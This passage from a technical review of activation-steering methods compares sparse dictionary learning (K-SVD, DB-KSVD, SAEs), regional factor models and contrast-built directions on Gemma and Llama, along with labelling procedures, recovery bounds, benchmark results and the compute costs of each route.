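One activation entry can store two concepts with little error if they rarely occur together. Suppose the entry is h = a − b, where a ≥ 0 is the amount of formality in a text and b ≥ 0 is the amount of legal language. Then max(h, 0) recovers a and max(−h, 0) recovers b, except on texts that are both formal and legal. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the unexplained variance shrinks towards zero as the two concepts become rarer. A linear formula without the max leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained.

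The number of concepts active at once is the tighter limit. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of concepts that activations can store grows exponentially with the number of entries in each activation. But to read the concepts back with linear formulas, the number of entries must grow roughly with the square of the number of concepts active together. With a method that searches for sparse solutions, the number of entries only has to grow in proportion to the number of active concepts.

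A dictionary that is slightly too small can also need more directions to rebuild some activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers an idealised model in which every activation is a sum of a few well-separated directions in non-negative amounts. Roughly, any dictionary with one direction fewer that still rebuilds every activation perfectly must use twice as many directions for some activations.

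### Picking the active directions

Even with a known dictionary, there are about 7 × 10⁵³ ways to pick 20 active directions out of 4,096. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and practical methods look for approximate solutions.

The simplest is matching pursuit, which starts from the activation itself, r = h, and repeats

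r ← r − (r·zⱼ)zⱼ, where zⱼ is the direction with the largest |r·zⱼ|

until it has used the permitted number of directions. In the toy model with u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), take the activation 2u + w = (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product is 2.6 with u and 2.2 with w, so the method picks u with a coefficient of 2.6. This leaves (0, 0.8), and the second step picks w with a coefficient of 0.64. Both directions are right, but the coefficients should be 2 and 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by refitting all the chosen coefficients together after every pick.

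Neither version undoes a bad pick. If the dictionary also contained (2, 1)/√5, the direction halfway between u and w, its dot product of 2.68 would exceed u's 2.6, so both versions would pick it first.

### K-SVD

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, learn the dictionary as well. Their algorithm alternates between a pursuit step, which finds the coefficients for the current directions, and an update step, which goes through the directions one at a time. For each direction zⱼ it does the following:

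1. Take only the activations that currently use zⱼ.
2. Subtract the contributions of all the other directions from them, which leaves a residual matrix Eⱼ.
3. Replace zⱼ and its coefficients with the single direction and row of coefficients whose product is closest to Eⱼ.

The SVD solves the third step exactly. The new zⱼ is the first left singular vector of Eⱼ, and the new coefficients are the first right singular vector times the largest singular value.

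The SVD of all the toy activations returned a direction between u and w, because both concepts contributed to it. Here the subtraction removes the other concept first, so if the current coefficients are right, the activations 2u and u + w become 2u and u, and the SVD returns u. The restriction in the first step keeps the coefficients sparse, since an SVD over all the activations would give nearly every one of them a non-zero coefficient for zⱼ.

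If each activation may use only one direction, with a coefficient of 1, the best replacement for zⱼ is the average of the activations that use it. The algorithm then becomes K-means, which explains the name K-SVD. The reconstruction error never rises in the update step, but it can rise in the pursuit step, so convergence isn't guaranteed. Aharon and colleagues saw the algorithm converge in all their experiments. They also found it helpful to replace rarely used directions, and near-duplicates of other directions, with the example the dictionary currently reconstructs worst.

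The test problems were small. In one test, the method recovered 50 known directions, each with 20 entries, from 1,500 artificial examples. In another, it learned 441 directions from 11,000 patches of face photographs.

### From weeks to minutes

Later versions of K-SVD handled hundreds of directions and tens of thousands of examples, still far too few for a language model. Valentin and colleagues scaled the method to that size with DB-KSVD (double-batch K-SVD), posted in May 2025 and revised in 2026. The inner batching splits the directions into random groups, and 128 processor threads each update one direction of a group in parallel before sharing the results. The outer batching uses a new set of 65,536 activations in each iteration instead of the whole dataset.

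Two shortcuts save most of the remaining work. Matching pursuit needs the dot products between directions and activations, and between pairs of directions, so the program computes these once, stores them in two tables, and then only looks up and adds numbers. The update step computes only the top singular vector, from a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of activations.

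A run with 4,096 directions and 20 active per activation took about 8 minutes on 2.6 million activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Valentin and colleagues estimated, by scaling up from a smaller problem, that ordinary K-SVD would have taken over 30 days. Using 80 active directions instead of 20 increased the time per batch from 5.5 to 338 seconds, so a full run of 40 batches would take nearly four hours.

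### What two optimisers with similar scores suggest

Valentin and colleagues compared the dictionaries with SAEs on six SAEBench tests. Sparse probing, described earlier, is one. The others measure:

- how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation
- how well a language model can describe each direction
- whether removing a few directions removes an unwanted association from a classifier
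- whether one can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others
- how often a general direction fails to respond because a narrower one has taken over the case (called absorption)

With 4,096 directions, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on everything except descriptions and one sparse probing setting. It roughly matched the newer SAE designs, again except on descriptions. With 16,384 directions the results were similar, except that DB-KSVD did much better than almost all the SAEs on absorption. A Matryoshka version, which fits a first group of 256 directions alone and then fits later groups to what the earlier ones leave unexplained, improved descriptions and absorption at the smaller size but slightly worsened two other scores. Matryoshka SAEs show the same trade-off.

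Valentin and colleagues conclude that SAEs find strong solutions, and that both methods may be close to the limit for problems of this size. The first conclusion is reasonable, because if a slower, more careful search for the coefficients gives about the same scores, then estimating them all in one step, an apparent weakness of SAEs, probably isn't what limits SAEs' performance. The second is more speculative, because two methods that minimise the same error on the same kind of data can fall short in the same way.

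On activations from the image model DINOv2-B with 32 active directions, DB-KSVD explained slightly more variance than the SAE (82% against 79%), but a single SAE coefficient predicted an image's class better (93% against 89%). The researchers computed the coefficients for both dictionaries with matching pursuit in this test, so the differences must come from the directions.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows when the one-step guess does matter. On artificial activations of length 1, each an exact sum of 40 out of 4,096 directions, an SAE with the usual encoder left a squared error of 0.318, while an encoder that refines its guess over five steps left 0.001. On real activations from Pythia-160M, the same change lowered the error only from 0.179 to 0.148. Sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation scores barely changed, and the score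 for removing unwanted associations fell. Perhaps real activations aren't exact sums of 40 directions, so refining the guess helps less.

Matching pursuit can also serve as the encoder of an SAE, as in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). One can then change the number of active directions after training, and the reconstruction keeps improving as that number grows, whereas a ReLU SAE's reconstruction levels off.

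This suggests that replacing an SAE with K-SVD would change steering little, though nobody has tested it directly. None of the six tests involves adding a direction and scoring the resulting text. About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients are negative, compared with about 5% for the SAEs, so one would have to check both the positive and negative ends of each direction, as with ICA.

### How many active directions can one recover?

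Recovery depends on how much the directions overlap. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. If an activation is an exact sum of s directions and

s < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no other set of s or fewer directions gives the same activation, and orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right one. With μ = 0.6, as in the toy model, the bound is 1.33, so it covers only activations that use a single direction. With μ = 0.3 it allows two.

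When a dictionary has more directions than entries, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound gives the minimum for k directions with d entries:

μ ≥ √((k − d) / (d(k − 1)))

For Gemma-2-2B, where d = 2,304, the best possible dictionaries would allow the following:

| Directions in the dictionary | Lowest possible coherence | Active directions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.0138 | 36 |
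| 16,384 | 0.0193 | 26 |
| Very many more than 2,304 | 0.0208 (1/√2304) | 24 |

Valentin and colleagues tested 20, 40 and 80 active directions, and Top-k SAEs commonly use between 32 and 150. Of these settings, only 20 falls within the guarantee at both dictionary sizes, and only if the dictionary is ideal. The directions in real dictionaries overlap much more. DB-KSVD dictionaries with 4,096 directions contained many pairs with cosine similarities close to 1, especially when few directions were active, so the formula gives no guarantee for these dictionaries. The Matryoshka version reduced the overlap considerably.

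The bound is pessimistic, though, because it depends only on the worst pair of directions in the dictionary. For the artificial activations that Nelson and colleagues built, which had 768 entries each, the bound would guarantee only 15 active directions even with an ideal dictionary of 4,096. Yet with 40 active, two runs of their five-step SAE returned almost the same directions and reconstructed the activations almost perfectly.

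Two directions that never occur in the same text can overlap without causing confusion. Nelson and colleagues therefore measure overlap only within sets of directions that the encoder is likely to confuse or use together. Their measure is 0 if the directions are perpendicular. On Pythia-160M it was 0.183 for a standard Top-k SAE and 0.114 after they added a training penalty on overlap. Their recovery theorem also requires a small reconstruction error, but the error on real activations was still 15% to 18% of the squared length.

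All this assumes that the dictionary is known. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the data needed to learn one, which grows with the square of the number of directions, so going from 4,096 to 16,384 directions should require about 16 times as many activations. They used 2.6 million for both. They point out that the reconstruction error stopped improving after about 1.3 million at either size, but this is only weak evidence that they had enough data, since a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still have the wrong directions.

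### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, avoid the search over combinations by giving up the idea that one list of directions serves every activation. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It assumes that every activation comes from one of many regions, and that within region j

h = μⱼ + Wⱼc + ε

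The vector μⱼ, called the centroid, is the centre of the region. The columns of Wⱼ are its local directions, the vector c holds the amount of each, and ε is noise that is independent for every entry. Both c and ε follow bell curves, so each region is a stretched cloud of points, and the whole model is a weighted sum of clouds:

p(h) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(h; μⱼ, WⱼWⱼᵀ + Ψ)

Here πⱼ is the share of activations in region j, N is the multivariate normal distribution, and Ψ holds the noise variances. Training starts from K-means centroids and adjusts all the parameters by gradient descent to maximise the probability of the observed activations.

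Shafran, Ronen and colleagues trained models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each region has 10 local directions. The largest model has 352,000 vectors, but describing an activation takes little more than one region and an amount for each of its 10 directions. Finding the region is easy because it only requires comparing 32,000 probabilities.

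One region in Llama covers film and television genres. Its centroid promotes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "fantasy". One local direction promotes "detective" and "spy", and another promotes "television" and "series". A narrower region covers the word "National", with local directions for sports leagues and for committees. A concept often spans several regions. For 61% of the regions examined, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme, and for 20% all three did.

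The rotation problem also occurs within each region. Rotating the columns of Wⱼ leaves WⱼWⱼᵀ unchanged, so the data determine the region's 10-dimensional subspace but not the individual directions that span it. Individual directions can look meaningful, as in these examples, but another training run could return different mixtures of them.

### Steering towards a region

The centroid is a location, so instead of adding it, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way there:

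h′ = (1 − α)h + αμⱼ

with α between 0 and 1. A local direction works like an ordinary steering direction, h′ = h + Wⱼv, where v sets the amount of each column.

The first formula equals h + α(μⱼ − h), so unlike difference-in-means, it gives each activation its own shift, which shrinks as the activation approaches the centroid μⱼ. In the earlier example, formal replies averaged (5, 3) and casual ones (2, 2). If (5, 3) is the centroid, then α = 0.5 moves an average casual activation to (3.5, 2.5) and leaves an average formal one where it is. Adding half the difference-in-means vector would move the formal one to (6.5, 3.5). However, moving an activation halfway to the centroid also halves whatever else it contained.

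The steering test used the same prompt and the same concept and fluency ratings as the SNMF test, on 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE directions per layer. Centroids scored higher than SAEs and difference-in-means in most settings. Their median score was about twice as high in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve scores. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which trains a direction on labelled examples, did better than all the unsupervised methods.

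There are reasons to discount the margin over difference-in-means. The researchers built those vectors for the concepts in the SAE descriptions, so centroids and difference-in-means were aiming at different concepts. A broad region such as film genres may be easier to express than a typical SAE concept. (The SNMF study was more careful here and built contrast vectors for each method's own list.)

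Centroids also had a narrower lead over SAE directions in a smaller test at layer 18 of Gemma, with 100 units per method. The mean scores were 0.24 for centroids and 0.195 for SAE directions, with standard deviations of about 0.2, so the difference could be noise. In the same test, adding the centroid scored only 0.12, which supports moving towards it instead.

Centroids score higher than SAEs on concept but somewhat lower on fluency. In Gemma's layer 18, fluency averaged about 0.85 with 32,000 regions and 1.0 with SAEs. The local directions have no steering scores, only lists of the words they promote.

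### Finding where the model stores a variable

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues also used a localisation benchmark called MIB. The task is to find the part of an activation that holds one variable, such as the continent a city is in, and change the model's answer by intervening on that part alone. A second task concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Accuracy at the best layer was:

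| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Regions | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 69.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma: language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma: country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma: answer position | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Llama: continent | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama: language | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 69.1% |
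| Llama: country | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Llama: answer position | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

DBM and DAS are supervised. DBM learns which entries of the activation to change, and DAS learns the directions themselves. The regional model beat SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five, and came close to DAS except on answer position. It was partly supervised too, because the researchers used DBM to select among its centroids and local directions. They also fitted small versions, with 25 to 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training prompts, while the SAEs were trained on general text.

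### Compared with one small global factorisation

The most useful control replaced the regions with a single global factor analysis that had as many directions as one region. It matched the regional model on the city variables, so the regions added nothing there. On answer position it scored only about 35% in both language models, while the regional model scored 80% and 71%. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues take this as evidence that harder tasks need local structure. But PCA is also global, and it scored 78% and 74% on the same task, presumably because it had more directions to choose from than the control, which had at most 50. A larger global factorisation might have closed the gap.

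The clearest gain is that a large dictionary or a set of local regions can describe a wide range of ordinary text, which SNMF on 200 sentences can't. Both need millions of activations, and both return thousands of directions that someone has to search to find the one they want. Nobody has compared SNMF with region centroids on the same concepts, so it is unknown whether the extra directions steer better.

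Regions are also hard to combine. A global factor for formality can apply to a contract, a menu or a love letter. A centroid is an average over one part of activation space, so moving towards the centre of a region full of formal contracts also adds legal language. To represent 20 independent concepts that are each present or absent, a dictionary needs 20 directions, whereas a model with only centroids would need 2²⁰ of them, or about a million. Local directions lower that number by letting one region cover many combinations, but a region that covered all of them would need 20 local directions, and the model would be a global factorisation again.

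## What does each route cost once labelling and selection are counted?

A contrast set comes with a label because someone chose the concept before writing the examples, but the directions from a factorisation are unlabelled. Someone has to work out what each one means, which end of it to use, how strongly to apply it, and whether the wanted concept is among them. These steps take model calls and GPU time, and can use more compute than the factorisation itself.

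### Labelling a factor

The most common way to label a factor is to read the texts that activate it, as Shafran and colleagues do with GPT-4o-mini. One factor in Llama was strongest in phrases about stone carvings, ancient narratives and dusty archives, and GPT-4o-mini labelled it "historical documentation". The prompt tells GPT-4o-mini to look for the simplest connection, and to ignore the surrounding words if the tokens alone explain the pattern. This probably favours labels about words over labels about style. For example, GPT-4o-mini could label a formality factor that is strongest on "hereby" and "kindly" as old-fashioned adverbs.

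A good label should predict which other passages activate the direction. SAEBench scores labels on this, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses that score to rate SAEs. A language model writes a description from 15 short passages, then reads 14 new ones and picks those it expects to activate the direction. The score is the share of the 14 it classifies correctly. Ten of them are random passages, most of which presumably don't activate the direction, so a model that always answered "none" would score about 71%.

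The alternative is to multiply a direction by the model's output matrix and read off the words it promotes, a shortcut called the logit lens. This needs no text, but it skips all the layers between the direction and the output.

Shafran and colleagues use activating texts for early layers and promoted tokens for late ones. In early layers, activations still mostly reflect the token the model has just read, so activating texts are informative. Promoted tokens can mislead there, because applying the output matrix directly to a direction skips the many later layers that would transform its effect. Near the end of the network, activations are mostly used to predict the next token. A direction that makes the model write "hair" is then active on whatever words come before "hair", which may have nothing in common, whereas the output matrix shows "hair" directly.

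### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this difference on 6,800 SAE directions from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each direction they list the 20 tokens it promotes most, according to the logit lens. They also collect 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the direction and note the most activating token in each. Then

input score = share of these activating tokens that are on the list of promoted tokens

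A high input score means that the direction mostly detects the words it is associated with.

The output score measures what happens when one amplifies the direction. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers add ten times the largest SAE coefficient to the direction's own coefficient. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list, with rank r and probability p, and compute

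P = p(1 − r/|V|)

output score = P with the direction amplified − P without it

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The rank hardly matters. A token with probability 0.01 can't rank below 100th, and Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is at least 0.9996. The output score is therefore close to the probability of the best-placed token on the list.

Few directions have both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. The reverse was true in the last third, and both scores were low in between. A direction at layer 8 associated with "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. At high strength it made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had been the previous word. A direction at layer 22 for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score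 of 0.81, and at moderate strength it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

The researchers then steered with the directions and counted how many of the 20 listed tokens appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all directions and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether a direction promotes those tokens.

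AxBench is a better test, since a judge model rates the text. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only directions with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9-fold) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2-fold). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered directions with the lower SAE scores that Wu and colleagues published. They also averaged the ratings on each scale over a concept's replies before taking the harmonic mean, which can inflate scores and may partly explain why even their unfiltered directions beat the published ones.

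The filter also improves the average by dropping concepts. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the sample of random directions. That is fine for someone who wants any direction that works, but it may remove the direction for a particular concept that someone wants. The score also depends on a concept showing up as particular next words. A direction that makes a whole reply more formal might not raise any single word much after "In my experience,".

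### Do interpretable directions steer better?

Choosing directions by how clear their labels are would save a lot of testing if clear directions steered better. Wang and colleagues checked this with 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's interpretability score with its average steering score on 100 concepts. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.298, which means the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest (0.54) for SAEs with about 50 active directions per token and absent or slightly negative for those with 520 or more.

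These correlations compare whole SAEs. They don't show whether the most interpretable directions within one SAE steer best, which is what someone choosing a direction needs to know. The high floor of the interpretability score may also have narrowed the differences between SAEs and weakened the correlation.

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to select directions that ignores labels. They amplify a direction on a neutral prompt and measure how much the log-probability of the model's top next token changes. If it goes from 0.2 to 0.8, for instance, the change is log 4, or about 1.39. They keep the directions with the largest changes either way. The average steering scores were:

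| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in top token's probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The directions that disturb the model's predictions most tend to be the ones that steer it. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers tried several cut-offs for each SAE and kept the one with the best steering score.

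The reported correlation of −0.07 is between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, so it doesn't establish the paper's claim that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after selection. An SAE that starts with a higher score has less room for a large percentage gain, so interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection. Whether or not they do, a clear label is weak evidence that a direction will steer, and a short causal test is more informative.

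### Fixing the sign and choosing the strength

Which end of a direction carries the concept depends on the method. An SAE has non-negative coefficients, so the positive end matches the activating texts. The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so Mallavarapu and Gu have their judge decide which of the two steered texts shows more of the named quality. Valentin and colleagues flip a DB-KSVD direction if its average non-zero coefficient is negative, so that they label it from the texts where it is usually active. The software described in *EasySteer* (2025) projects positive and negative examples onto a PCA direction and flips it if the negatives score higher, but this needs a contrast set.

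SNMF factors need a test of both signs despite their non-negative coefficients, because some neuron groups suppress the concept that activates them.

Choosing a strength usually takes more work, because each direction needs its own value. Mallavarapu and Gu instead used a single strength of 0.6, after finding that text stayed coherent up to about 0.75. Arad and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept on AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE directions to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tried 20 strengths with 20 replies each, or 400 replies per direction.

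The dictionary may help narrow the search. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that how crowded a direction's neighbourhood is, and how similar its nearest neighbour is, partly predict how much steering strength it needs. The rank correlations reached 0.55 in absolute value, and both measures can be computed without running the model. On Qwen3-8B, however, they predicted only whether a direction would steer at all, and in both models they worked less well in deep layers. They could shorten a sweep of strengths but not replace it.

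### Matching a factor to a wanted concept

Someone with a concept in mind can search the labels, which takes no extra work if the labels exist and use similar words. If that fails, they need example texts with and without the concept. They can run these through the model and rank the factors by how well their coefficients separate the two groups. Suslik and colleagues did this for SNMF using a ratio of average coefficients.

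A factor that separates the texts well may not steer well. Wu and colleagues also picked SAE directions by how reliably each one ranked texts with the concept above texts without it. These directions had a steering score of 0.186 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, against 0.191 for directions matched by label. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the directions with the highest statistical scores were not the best for steering. An SAE may split one concept over several directions. The paper found that directions similar to a probe's direction steered about equally well, so it suggests adding these to the selection.

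It is sensible to shortlist candidate directions using labels or examples, narrow the list with a one-token causal test, and run a full steering test only on those that remain. But if shortlisting requires examples of the concept, factorisation no longer avoids writing a contrast set. The set is then used to choose a direction instead of computing one, and can perhaps be smaller.

### What extraction costs

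Public SAEs are free to download but take a lot of compute and storage to make. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind suite of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million directions in total. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, and used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 took. The storage and compute totals are for the whole project, which covered every layer of two models and parts of a third. A single SAE takes much less compute. Training one with 131,000 directions took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion activations would take about a day, not counting the work of producing and storing them.

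Smaller SAEs need far less training data and compute. Wang and colleagues used about 500 million tokens to train SAEs with 16,384 directions each. The 30 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B took 17 hours to train on two GPUs.

The next table compares the routes by how many activations they use. For scale, it also converts each count into the equivalent number of 144-sentence contrast sets, the size Shafran and colleagues used, at 20 tokens per sentence.

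| Route | Activations | Same number as in | Reported hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE by Lieberum and colleagues | 4–16 billion | 1.4–5.6 million contrast sets | about a day on 8 TPU chips for 131,000 directions |
| SAE by Wang and colleagues | 500 million | 174,000 contrast sets | 17 hours for 30 SAEs on 2 GPUs |
| DB-KSVD, 4,096 directions | 2.6 million | 910 contrast sets | 8 minutes with 128 CPU threads and 80 GB of memory |
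| ICA, one layer | 1 million | 350 contrast sets | GPU; 2,741 iterations for 12 layers of GPT-2 Small |
| SNMF, 100 factors | about 4,000 | 1.4 contrast sets | about 3,300 rounds from a random start |
| PCA, one prompt | 30 averages | about 1 contrast set, at 100 tokens per completion | 30 completions |

Large dictionaries can use existing text, whereas someone has to write a contrast set. They would almost never be worth training if most of the resources went into activations. The activations for an ICA fit on Gemma-2-2B take about 9 GB at 32-bit precision, so Liu and Han present ICA as a first look at a layer, before deciding whether a larger dictionary is worth training.

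PCA on one prompt takes the least work of any route, but the work must be repeated for each new prompt. The writing tool by Mallavarapu and Gu needs 30 new completions per prompt, or 14,400 over 480 prompts.

Large dictionaries also need more labels. Labelling an SAE with 16,384 directions takes at least 16,384 model calls, as many as writing 114 contrast sets. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, 8 minutes per 1,000 directions, describing and checking all of them would take a little over two hours. Computing an output score for every direction would take about 27 hours on one GPU, based on the 6 seconds per direction that Arad and colleagues needed.

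### The arithmetic for 100 concepts

In the SNMF study, GPT-4o-mini wrote 144 sentences for each difference-in-means vector, or 14,400 for 100 concepts. To avoid repetition, each prompt included all the earlier sentences from the same side of the contrast set, which adds up to about 10 million input tokens. SNMF needed 200 sentences in total and one label for each of its 100 factors.

The steering test is the same for both. Seven strengths, two signs and eight completions make 112 completions per direction, or 11,200 for 100 directions. The judge then rates each completion for concept and fluency:

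| Model calls for 100 directions | Difference-in-means | SNMF |
|---|---|---|
| Writing sentences | 14,400 | 200 |
| Writing labels | 0 | 100 |
| Steered completions | 11,200 | 11,200 |
| Judge ratings | 22,400 | 22,400 |
| Total | 48,000 | 33,900 |

Factorisation cuts the cost of extraction by 98% but the total cost by only 29%. The calls aren't equally expensive, since those to the steered model run on one's own hardware and the others go to a commercial model. Judge models also make mistakes, and checking their ratings would add to the cost of both routes.

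Testing can exceed extraction by even more when measured in time. Wang and colleagues took 15 hours and paid about 5 dollars in judge fees to test one Gemma-2-2B SAE on 100 concepts. Testing all 30 SAEs at that rate would take 450 hours, 26 times as long as training them. For Gemma-2-9B, training 30 SAEs took 60 hours and testing one took 23.

### When the fixed cost pays off

If someone can tell from the labels which factors they want and tests only those, both routes need the same number of testing calls per concept and differ only in extraction. SNMF takes 300 extraction calls regardless of the number of concepts, while a contrast set takes 144 per concept, so factorisation needs fewer calls from the third concept onwards. An SAE with public labels needs fewer calls than contrast sets from the first concept.

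This assumes that the wanted concepts are among the factors. To find named concepts with SNMF, Suslik and colleagues factorised 600 sentences for each one, four times as many as in a contrast set here, though they took the sentences from Wikipedia instead of having a model write them. With that procedure, the work grows with each new concept instead of staying fixed.

The balance also changes if factors must be tested to find the useful ones. Each SNMF factor takes 339 calls to extract, label and test, while each contrast-built direction takes 480. If a share q of the tested factors is useful, each useful factor takes 339/q calls, so factorisation needs fewer calls only if q is above about 71%. Contrast-built directions sometimes fail too, though not by finding a concept nobody wanted, and these failures lower the threshold.

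Computing output scores to screen 100 factors before testing takes about 10 minutes on one GPU. If 60% of them failed at a threshold of 0.01, as in the sample by Arad and colleagues, the testing calls would fall from 33,600 to 13,440. That sample contained SAE directions from all layers, so the share that fails could be quite different for SNMF factors.

Knowing the sign matters almost as much. A contrast-built direction already points towards its concept, so it doesn't need the 56 completions with the opposite sign. Skipping them reduces its total to 312 calls, fewer than an SNMF factor needs when tested with both signs. But checking first which end of the factor promotes the words in its label halves the factor's tests too, and reduces its total to 171 calls.

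## Do factorised directions steer as well as contrast-built ones?

Direct comparisons of factorised and contrast-built directions conflict. Difference-in-means beat SAE directions on the best-known benchmark, but SAE directions did better on some narrower tests. PCA ranked near the bottom in one study and near the top in another.

### AxBench

In AxBench, released in January 2025, Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of public SAE directions, so every concept comes with an SAE direction that should represent it. For each concept they also generated 72 positive and 72 negative examples for the other methods, at a cost of under a cent.

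AxBench compared the steering methods with prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and with three kinds of fine-tuning on the positive examples. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, LoRA trains small matrices that modify them, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. The paper also introduces ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction by making the positive examples more likely.

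The table gives steering scores out of 2. The last column comes from a separate test of how well each method distinguishes texts with the concept from texts without it. It shows the probability, averaged over the four layers, that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection |
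|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE direction | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
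| PCA | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.652 |

Difference-in-means beat the SAE directions at every layer, scoring about 70% higher at the earlier layer of each model but only 13% to 18% higher at the later one. In concept-by-concept comparisons, it won 59% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

Detection is easier than steering. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, and difference-in-means was the best detector despite steering weakly.

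The benchmark's design helps the SAEs by taking concepts from the SAE's own list, so it never includes a concept that the dictionary lacks. But it also hurts them because the labels are often poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When they used the labelled examples to pick directions instead, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version they were steering.

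The SAE directions that Arad and colleagues kept after filtering by output score averaged 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Difference-in-means averaged 0.322, but over all 500 concepts, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

PCA's score is weak evidence about how well PCA discovers directions. Wu and colleagues took the positive examples for one concept, subtracted their average and kept the first principal component. If all 72 examples are formal, subtracting the average removes most of the formality, and the first component shows how the examples differ from one another. Im and Li make a similar point about running PCA on paired differences. In an ideal case, where every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector, the differences have no variance and the first component is undefined.

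Wu and colleagues found that including the negative examples made no significant difference, probably because tokens within a text differ from each other more than the two groups do. Their main results don't include a random vector for comparison, so they don't show whether PCA's average of 0.105 is better than chance.

### Labelling SAE directions from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that SAE directions steer much better if one labels them differently. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own questions. Their procedure for Gemma-2-9B runs as follows:

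1. Run the posts through the model and an SAE with 131,000 directions, and record the share of each post's tokens on which each direction is active.
2. Treat a direction as predicting a tag when that share exceeds a threshold, and score every pair of direction and tag by how well the predictions match the real tags.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and directions with an output score below 0.001.
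4. Keep the 50 best pairs.

The score in step 2 is a calibrated F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN), with c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts that the direction finds, FP the number of untagged posts it wrongly picks out, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a share that the researcher chooses. With c = 1 this is the ordinary F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, which makes false positives lower the score heavily.

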